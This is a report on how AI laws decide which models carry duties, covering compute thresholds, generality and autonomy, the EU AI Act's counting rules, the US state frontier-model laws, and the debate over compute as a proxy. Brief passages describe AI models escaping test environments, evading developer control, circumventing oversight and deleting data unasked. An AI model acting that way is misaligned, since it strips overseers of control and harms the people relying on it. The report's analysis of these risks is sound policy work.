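# What regulatory triggers based on compute, generality and autonomy actually track

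## What a regulatory trigger is, and the three properties it may be measuring

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) give companies and public bodies duties such as testing a product before selling it, documenting how it works, reporting accidents and keeping a person in charge. These duties are not meant for ordinary software such as spreadsheets, so each law needs a condition, called a trigger, that determines when they apply. Legislators have so far relied mainly on four kinds of trigger: thresholds on the amount of computation that went into a model, categories for models that can do many different things, lists of sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and, in a few sectors such as road transport, rules about how far a machine may run by itself.

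The simplest trigger would be the term "AI", but *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) advises against it. Schuett compared definitions from computer scientists, legal scholars and governments against six requirements. A legal definition should cover every case that needs regulation and no others, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. He found the existing definitions vague and far too broad. Many of them would cover a program that plays board games, because it can achieve goals, even though it needs no regulation. Schuett recommends that legislators start from the risk they want to reduce and describe its main causes, which may lie in how a system is made, what people use it for or what it can do. Today's triggers fall roughly into the same classes. A computation threshold describes how a model was made, a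 list of sensitive uses describes its application, and a general-purpose category describes what it can do.

Few of these triggers measure danger itself, such as whether an AI system may help someone build a weapon or slip out of its operator's control. A law written simply for "dangerous systems" would be hard to apply, because a company has to know before it releases a product whether the law covers it, and experts do not agree on what a dangerous property looks like or how to detect one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that much of the value of regulating the most advanced systems lies in gathering evidence before dangerous properties appear, which is impossible under a trigger that requires those properties to be present already.

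Legislators therefore usually pick a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they care about. Alcohol laws set a minimum age, for example, because a shopkeeper can check a customer's date of birth but not their judgement. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise the current proxies for AI but accept using proxies in general, since "the law uses proxies all the time".

A proxy is over-inclusive when it catches cases that need no regulation, as the age limit catches a sensible seventeen-year-old, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do, as the age limit misses a reckless man of forty. In Schuett's AI examples, a law for every machine that can sense and handle physical objects would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots, while a law for every system that achieves its goals would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that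 car fails to achieve its goals. Moving a threshold up or down only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Schuett prefers to combine conditions, such as in a rule for facial recognition, in law enforcement, by systems of one technical type. But every condition joined with an "and" makes the covered set smaller, so this method can reduce over-inclusion but never under-inclusion.

### Capability, generality and agency

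Behind the proxies there is often one of three properties, which public debate tends to run together under words like "powerful" or "advanced".

Capability is how well a system performs the tasks it can do. A pocket calculator is very capable at multiplication, because it multiplies eight-digit numbers faster than any person. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do. A chat assistant that translates a letter, explains a tax form and suggests a dinner from what is in the fridge is fairly general, even if it does none of these especially well. Agency is the pursuit of goals by choosing and taking actions over several steps. A robot vacuum cleaner has some agency, because it maps the room, steers around chair legs and returns to its dock when the battery runs low.

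"Agency" is the hardest term to define. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no widely accepted definition of an AI agent, and even leading developers emphasize different things: OpenAI the independent completion of tasks on a user's behalf, Anthropic the control that a language model (a model trained on large amounts of text) has over its own process and tools. A more useful marker of agency is whether a system works in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe how an agent plans its next move, acts on its surroundings, observes the outcome and starts again. A chatbot that gives a single answer to a single question has no such loop. Self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation do, as Reid and colleagues point out, so agency is neither new nor unique to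 language models.

Capability, generality and agency do not always go together. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates four systems from 0 to 5 on generality, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, efficacy (how strongly a system can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people) and autonomy (independence from human direction). Goal complexity and efficacy together come close to agency, and the paper does not rate capability separately.

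| System | Generality | Goal complexity | Efficacy | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (language model with tools) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo (driverless car) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but has almost no generality, because it can do nothing else. ChatGPT-3.5 was general but could affect the world outside the conversation only through the person reading its answers. The car rates two steps above the chatbot on efficacy and on autonomy but one step below it on generality, so a trigger based on generality alone would cover the chatbot first. These ratings are the two authors' judgements, not measurements, and the language models of 2026 would score differently. Other raters might well see no gap in generality, but the two-step gaps are harder to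 dispute because only the car can physically injure someone directly.

### Autonomy, and who decides it

Autonomy is how much an operator leaves a system to do without a human approving each step. It differs from agency, which concerns what the system does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference with two examples. An agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs continuously in the background without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy. The paper defines agency more by the system's action space (everything it is able to do, given its tools and permissions) than by its pursuit of goals, but the distinction applies to both senses of agency. It concludes that a developer can treat autonomy as a design decision, separate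 from capability.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) reach the same view in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil. They compare AI systems to employees, who may be fully able to do a task alone and still need approval first. Their scheme, like that of Feng and colleagues, has five levels of autonomy. Technical ability determines only the highest level a system could be given. How far below that level it stays depends on the likely consequences of an error and whether anyone can undo them. For example, engineers can reverse an agent's changes to a code repository, but nobody can recall control commands that it has already executed in a chemical process.

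Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, whereas one would expect jumps at each new release if it depended on the model alone. New users let the agent run without approving its actions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions behind them. The evidence is limited, since the median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds, the longest ones shortened somewhat after mid-January, and all the data come from one product whose users are mostly programmers. Still, the data fit Anthropic's description of autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system" but something that the model, the user's oversight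 and the product's design produce together. This is a problem for legislators, because measuring a model before release cannot capture a degree of autonomy that users determine afterwards.

More autonomy does not by itself mean more risk, either. Anthropic used its own model to score almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are rough, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulations.

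### Agency-related risk

Agency-related risk is the risk of harm that arises because an AI system itself acts, as distinct from harm that a person does with its output. For example, an office manager might tell an agent with access to the company's files to free up storage, and the agent might delete the only copy of the customer records. Nobody chose to delete them, and no human step came between the agent's decision and the damage. By contrast, if a man asks a chatbot for a convincing letter from a bank and posts it to pensioners to get at their savings, he chooses and commits the fraud using text the chatbot produced.

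Zheng and colleagues place the change at the point where an agent stops recommending and starts executing, because then "failures become actions rather than advice". A person may notice bad advice before acting on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, has separate chapters for malicious use and for malfunctions, which include loss of control. This distinction can also determine who is liable. Under a liability proposal by Dean Ball, summarised in the forum post *Liability for misuse of models*, a safe harbour would protect developers in some cases, but not if a model broke out of its test environment and began defrauding people.

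A criminal who sends an agent to break into computers has chosen the harm, but the harm depends on the agent's ability to act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists acute misuse, crises of accountability and loss of control together as concerns about powerful agents. A trigger tied to agency would therefore cover some misuse as well as harms that nobody chose.

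### Models, systems and FLOP

A model is the trained network, in effect a very large set of numbers used to turn an input into an output. A system is the model together with the interface, tools and permissions that make it usable. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The same model can run behind a plain chat window and inside an agent that sends e-mail and spends money, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect its ratings to differ hugely between the two.

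Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* criticises most policy discussion for focusing on the model, although an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its environment and the software that runs its loop. The model still matters, because even a good scaffold of tools and software makes a poor agent if the model can't plan several steps ahead and use tools well. Reid and colleagues trace much of the recent progress to training that rewards models for these abilities.

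Training compute, by contrast, is a property of the model alone. It is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model needs extra safety duties if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A processor's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and one that performs 10^15 FLOP per second would take 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach that threshold. Ten thousand such processors running at full speed would take less than twelve days.

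*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) explains that regulators like training compute as a measure because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can quantify it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "a very imperfect proxy for a model's risk", and a count of training operations gives no information about the tools, permissions and supervision that an operator will choose later.

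### Four questions to put to a trigger

Two triggers that sound alike may work quite differently in practice. Four questions bring the differences out.

1. What does the trigger measure, and is that the property that worries the legislator or a proxy for it?
2. On what object does it measure this: a model, a system, a use or a company?
3. At what moment does the measurement take place: before training, at release or once the system is at work?
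4. Which duties follow when the condition is met?

Which object a trigger should measure is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would measure the company, for example by its yearly spending on AI research and development, because the technical features of models change too fast for a fixed threshold to stay meaningful. However, a company-based trigger does not measure what any single product can do. The timing of the measurement also limits what can be known. The size of a planned training run is known in advance, the field of use usually only at sale, and the degree of supervision only in operation.

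How much error is acceptable in a proxy depends on the duties it triggers. A false alarm matters little if the developer only has to submit a notification and run some tests, but it is a serious loss if it blocks a harmless product. Heim therefore wants compute thresholds to lead to notification and further scrutiny, not to fixed safety measures, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) likewise treats them as an initial filter, followed by extensive risk assessments. Light duties do not help when the trigger misses a dangerous system, because that system is never assessed.

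## How training-compute thresholds work in law

A compute threshold triggers legal duties in up to four steps. The developer estimates how many operations the model's training takes, compares the estimate with the legal threshold, notifies the authority if the estimate exceeds it, and then either carries out the duties or argues that its model should be exempt. The European Union's AI Act has all four steps, while the American state laws have fewer.

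The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The provider of any such model (usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must document how it works, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act places a model in this smaller group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute is only evidence of such capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, but its provider may contest the presumption.

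### Estimating the compute

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) describes two methods for estimating training compute. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The first method works from the design of the model. For many language models the training compute is approximately

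C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens (the words or pieces of words that the model learns from). The six comes from the two passes that training makes for every token. In the forward pass the model predicts the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves, and takes about four.

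Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63 times the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. It is still below 10^25 FLOP, so the company has the basic duties, but the model is not presumed to pose systemic risk. With the same number of parameters, the model would reach 10^25 FLOP if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

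Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can have a higher count than a large one. In the annex's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23. The formula applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so using the full parameter count would overstate their training compute.

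The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second and U the share of that speed they reach. The annex applies the formula to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50 per cent utilisation, the result is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The 50 per cent is an assumption. At 40 per cent, the result would be about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 threshold.

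Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. The true figure for the 70-billion-parameter model could therefore be between about 4.4 × 10^24 and 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still under 10^25. With an estimate of 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. A provider with that estimate does not have to notify yet, but the Commission expects it to monitor its compute use closely.

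### What counts as training compute

For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly changes the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it uses the Act's broader notion of "cumulative" compute, which generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

The cumulative total includes compute from pre-training, the large first run on general data, and from later training, such as fine-tuning on narrower data. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material that a model produces), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If it builds a model by merging the parameters of existing models, the compute used to train those models also counts.

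Several kinds of compute stay out of the total:

- tests of the finished model, including attacks by testers looking for weaknesses, because they do not improve it
- research experiments that help only through what people learn from them
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers
- the training of a parent model in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another

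The last exclusion probably matters most. A company might train a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, then use it to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's capabilities, but its total includes only the compute for its own training and for generating any unpublished training data with the larger model.

The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's life, so further training after release counts toward the total. If a provider releases a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 3 × 10^24 on further training, the total passes 10^25 and the provider has to notify the Commission. Compute used to run the model for users does not count, even though, as the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, it can exceed a widely used system's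 training compute by several orders of magnitude.

According to the article, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. An outsider's estimate of a model's compute may therefore be lower than the figure the provider must compare with the EU threshold.

### Notification, then rebuttal or compliance

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once its model reaches the threshold or once it knows that the model will. Providers often know before the model reaches it because they plan large training runs and reserve computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before pre-training starts. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider arrived at it.

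The provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The most natural argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, perhaps because its training run was inefficient. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence, and strongly advises providers to describe other features, such as the architecture, the training data and the expected use of tools. This is one of the few points in the procedure where information about how a model might act can influence the outcome, but only for models that have already crossed the threshold.

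The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Performance that counts as high-impact in 2025 may not in 2027, because "the most advanced models" used for comparison will have changed. The Commission does not accept safeguards such as filters or monitoring as grounds for exemption, because in its view the risk remains and the provider has to keep managing it.

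Arguing against classification does not postpone the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider has been subject to them since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the Commission informs the provider, who has to notify again if the relevant facts change substantially. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the provider. It can also designate models below the compute threshold, using criteria other than compute.

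A provider that does not rebut the presumption must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

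### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies adapt someone else's model. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. Under the guidelines, this happens in principle when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

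For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The number of parameters stays the same, so compute is proportional to the number of training tokens, and the company would have to train the model on more than five trillion additional tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion. A firm that fine-tunes it on ten billion tokens of its own documents uses about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, one fifteen-hundredth of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

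If a company modifying a model cannot determine or estimate the original's training compute, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. A company whose modification exceeds the applicable limit becomes a provider, but its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission and meet the full safety duties.

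The Commission chose a fraction because the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed number would be more lenient for small models. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed number. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a distinct covered model.

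Neither approach takes account of new tools or permissions, because adding them involves no training. Under EU law, a company that builds an unmodified model into an agent may be the provider of an AI system, with any duties that apply to it, while the original developer remains the provider of the model.

### The lines in force

California passed the first of the current American state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed to be general and usable for a wide range of tasks. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments aligning it with California's law on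 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and in November 2026 the published code still listed its effective date as 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

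Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office, set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It also set a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree.

| Law | Line | Revenue condition | Main duties | Date of effect |
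|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 to 55 | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | None | Notify; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risk; report serious incidents; protect the model | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year for the fuller duties | All: transparency report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
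| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
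| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 FLOP or more, with further criteria in the decree | None for these duties | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the life cycle; monitor and respond to safety incidents; submit the results to the ministry | 22 January 2026 |
| United States, Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations | None | Report to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 |

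California, New York and Illinois use the compute threshold differently from the EU, as part of the definition of a frontier model. A developer whose model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations therefore has no procedure for avoiding coverage by showing that the model is weak. The state laws also have no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold, so an excellent model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not covered.

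The rules for counting compute also differ. The three state laws count the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications, but they do not mention synthetic data or provide a counting method or margin of error. The same model could therefore have different totals under EU and California law. The state laws have no one-third rule. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train the model, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model seems to fall outside the definition.

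The laws differ in how their thresholds can be changed. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold by delegated act, without new legislation by Parliament and the member states, and is under pressure to raise it. South Korea's government can change its threshold by amending its decree. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Heim counts both among the strengths of training compute, so the review's criteria favour keeping compute as the measure.

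Training compute triggers the state laws, but the harms they address are much closer to agency-related risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In one kind, a model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In another, a model evades the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Large developers must also assess the risk that a model circumvents oversight while they use it internally. A developer has to consider these risks only if its model has crossed 10^26 operations, regardless of how much freedom to act the model has.

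### What a revenue condition adds

California, New York and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In California, smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They do not have to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk or send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

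Like any company-based trigger, the revenue condition does not measure what a model can do. Suppose a start-up with $80 million in revenue and several billion dollars from investors trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The start-up has only the lighter duties. If its revenue rises to $600 million the following year, the heavier duties apply from the next January, even if the model has not changed. If a large retailer had owned the start-up from the beginning, the retailer's sales would have counted and the heavier duties would have applied at once.

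Penalties follow the same division. California's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, and so does New York's, which rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has the same maximums as New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Smaller developers in California must report incidents, but the act's main penalty therefore does not apply if they fail to.

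New York's original RAISE Act combined the 10^26 threshold with compute costs above $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Amendments replaced the cost condition with one based on revenue. Revenue is easier to establish, since companies already report it for tax, but it covers all past sales, including those of products unrelated to AI, whereas training cost reflects how a company made its models. Spending on AI research and development, which Ball and Ramakrishnan propose measuring, would better reflect what a company is building.

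A reasonable case for the revenue condition is that a safety framework and a yearly audit cost money, which a company with large revenue can absorb more easily. Few companies without large revenue can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, so the condition probably excludes few models now. If computing keeps getting cheaper, more small companies will reach the compute threshold and the condition will exclude more models. SB 53's findings state the aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but they also warn that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

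## How well training compute predicts capability and autonomy

The laws in force use the number of operations spent on training to predict a model's capability and autonomy. The EU treats a high count as evidence that a model matches the most capable ones available. American state laws use the count to decide which developers must prepare for models that attack computers or evade control without human supervision. There is fairly good evidence that training compute predicts capability among large models of the same generation. The evidence that it predicts autonomy is much weaker, because a model's ability to act depends heavily on what developers and users do after the stage of training that uses the most compute.

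### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim connects compute to risk in three steps. Models trained with more compute have a lower loss, meaning that they make smaller errors when predicting text. Models with a lower loss tend to perform better on useful tasks. Better models tend to be riskier, partly because attackers can use their skills too and partly because people rely on them more, so failures do more damage. Researchers have studied the first step most thoroughly and call the regular relationship between compute and loss a scaling law. Every step has exceptions, and Heim describes compute as a "very crude proxy for risk".

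The other arguments for compute are practical. If a law depended on test scores, a developer could make its model do badly on the test without reducing its abilities. A developer that avoids a compute threshold by using less compute with the same methods gets a worse model. Compute also tracks spending. In 2024 Heim estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and for 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a low rental price and counting only the final large run. A compute threshold therefore exempts most small firms and universities, although less so each year, because the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years.

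Outsiders can check compute without seeing a model's design or data, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but this is harder in practice. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined the EU threshold in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Heim is a co-author, and the study gives their views, not the Commission's. They note that estimates based on a model's design and on its hardware can differ by a factor of two, so comparing them would expose only large under-reporting. Records from cloud companies would be better evidence, but about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, and a determined developer could split its training among several providers.

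Training compute is a crude measure, so Heim would use it only as a first filter. If later tests of a model show that early precautions were unnecessary, he would let the developer drop them. The EU's Digital Services Act uses audience size in a similar way. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create, although a large audience does not prove that a platform is harmful.

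### How close the fit is

Erben and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI's analysis of 231 language models. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI. Models trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting the next piece of text, but the relationship is weaker for the tasks people want models to do. Erben and colleagues report only a weak correlation between compute and performance across many tasks taken together, though it is strong enough to predict scores on existing tests. Compute does not reliably predict performance on a single task.

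Legislators worry about particular abilities, such as breaking into a network, rather than average performance across many tasks. Abilities can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although on several of these, larger models did better again with further scaling.

Predicting capability from training compute is difficult partly because the most productive stage of training has shifted. Pre-training used to account for almost all the compute. In 2024 Heim estimated that fine-tuning most models took around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training them, and recommended counting pre-training alone. Improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but Heim did not expect them to let a model skip several generations.

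DeepSeek used roughly 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on later training, and the model's reasoning improved disproportionately. Erben and colleagues caution that this is a single case, but they recommend counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, which is close to what the Commission now does for the 10^25 threshold. They also admit that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, which suggests that counting rules can quickly become outdated.

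### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in 2024 while leading the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents her argument to policymakers. It argues that compute does not determine capability, because cleaner data, better fine-tuning and new designs can all improve a model without a larger training run. It also argues that capability does not determine risk, which also depends on the training data, the setting in which people use the model and the developer's safety work.

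Cohere notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats in images, and that a year later other researchers solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. It also notes that Meta's Llama-3 language model with 8 billion parameters outperforms the older Falcon with 180 billion.

The comparison with Falcon is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because it concerns the number of parameters. Training compute also depends on the amount of training data, so a small model trained on a lot of text may be less far behind in compute than in size. The two models also come from different years, so the comparison shows that the same compute produces more capability as methods improve, which defenders of thresholds accept. It gives little reason to doubt that the largest training runs of any one year produce most of that year's strongest models.

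*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangerous abilities will probably appear in such models first. Regulators could set a threshold just above the current generation, test every model that crosses it, and raise it if the tests find nothing alarming. Without such a filter, they would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which large companies could afford but start-ups could not. Other filters, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release.

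Erben and colleagues accept Hooker's point that smaller models will acquire abilities that once took far more compute, and rely on the Commission's power to designate such models individually. Hooker also objects that 10^25 and 10^26 are arbitrary numbers. They reply that a threshold only has to separate the 10 to 20 most advanced models from the rest, and that regulators should adjust the number when better data or methods yield more capability from the same compute.

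These replies defend a threshold that is kept up to date and paired with another way to cover the models it misses. EU law allows both. The American state laws have no other way to cover those models, so Hooker's objection is much stronger against them.

Cohere also warned that developers might design their models around the threshold instead of reducing risk. Erben and colleagues share this concern and add that a rule based on counting compute can deter useful research. For example, when a developer merges two separately trained models, the compute adds up but the abilities do not increase in proportion, so a rule that counts both training runs overstates the danger of merging.

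### Getting the same ability for less compute

Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and model designs, reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years later by using about 1.25 × 10^24, which is an eighth as much and well below the EU's threshold.

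According to Erben and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, because developers put the compute saved by better methods into larger training runs. Ranking models by compute at any one time therefore remains informative about their ability, but a fixed amount of compute corresponds to a different level of ability each year.

Distillation has a similar effect, because the EU's count leaves out the parent model's training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, researchers used to need models with around 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent. Specialised training on well-chosen synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 per cent, with about 2 per cent more compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63 per cent. These small models seem to be less flexible than larger ones on other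 kinds of problem, so the example shows that little extra compute can produce a narrow ability, not general competence.

A developer can also use compute when the model runs. The model may write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. Erben and colleagues point out that such techniques may let relatively small models reach advanced capabilities. The training total excludes this run-time compute, so a model's compute would be the same under the law whether it replied instantly or reasoned for an hour.

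Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less total training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, because OpenAI had put more effort into later training on a smaller base model. This is an outside estimate, since OpenAI did not publish figures for either model. Epoch expected training runs to grow again once developers had expanded this later stage of training.

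### Compute against autonomy

The same two models can be used to test whether compute predicts the ability to act. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures this ability with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR collects tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records or estimates how long skilled people need for each. It then runs the model on the tasks as an agent, in a loop with access to tools, and works out how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

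METR estimated that an early version of GPT-4.5 could complete tasks about 30 minutes long. In August 2025 it estimated 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, with a range from about one hour to four and a half. If Epoch is right in estimating that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, which by METR's estimates could complete tasks more than four times as long.

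Two models from one company are too few to establish how well compute predicts capability, and the factor of four is rough. METR cautions that its estimates have wide margins of error and that its tasks are tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the model can work unsupervised, and a model that fails half of such tasks still needs someone to check its work. A time horizon is therefore closer to a measure of agency than of autonomy, because it shows what a model can do when allowed to act but not how much freedom an operator will give it.

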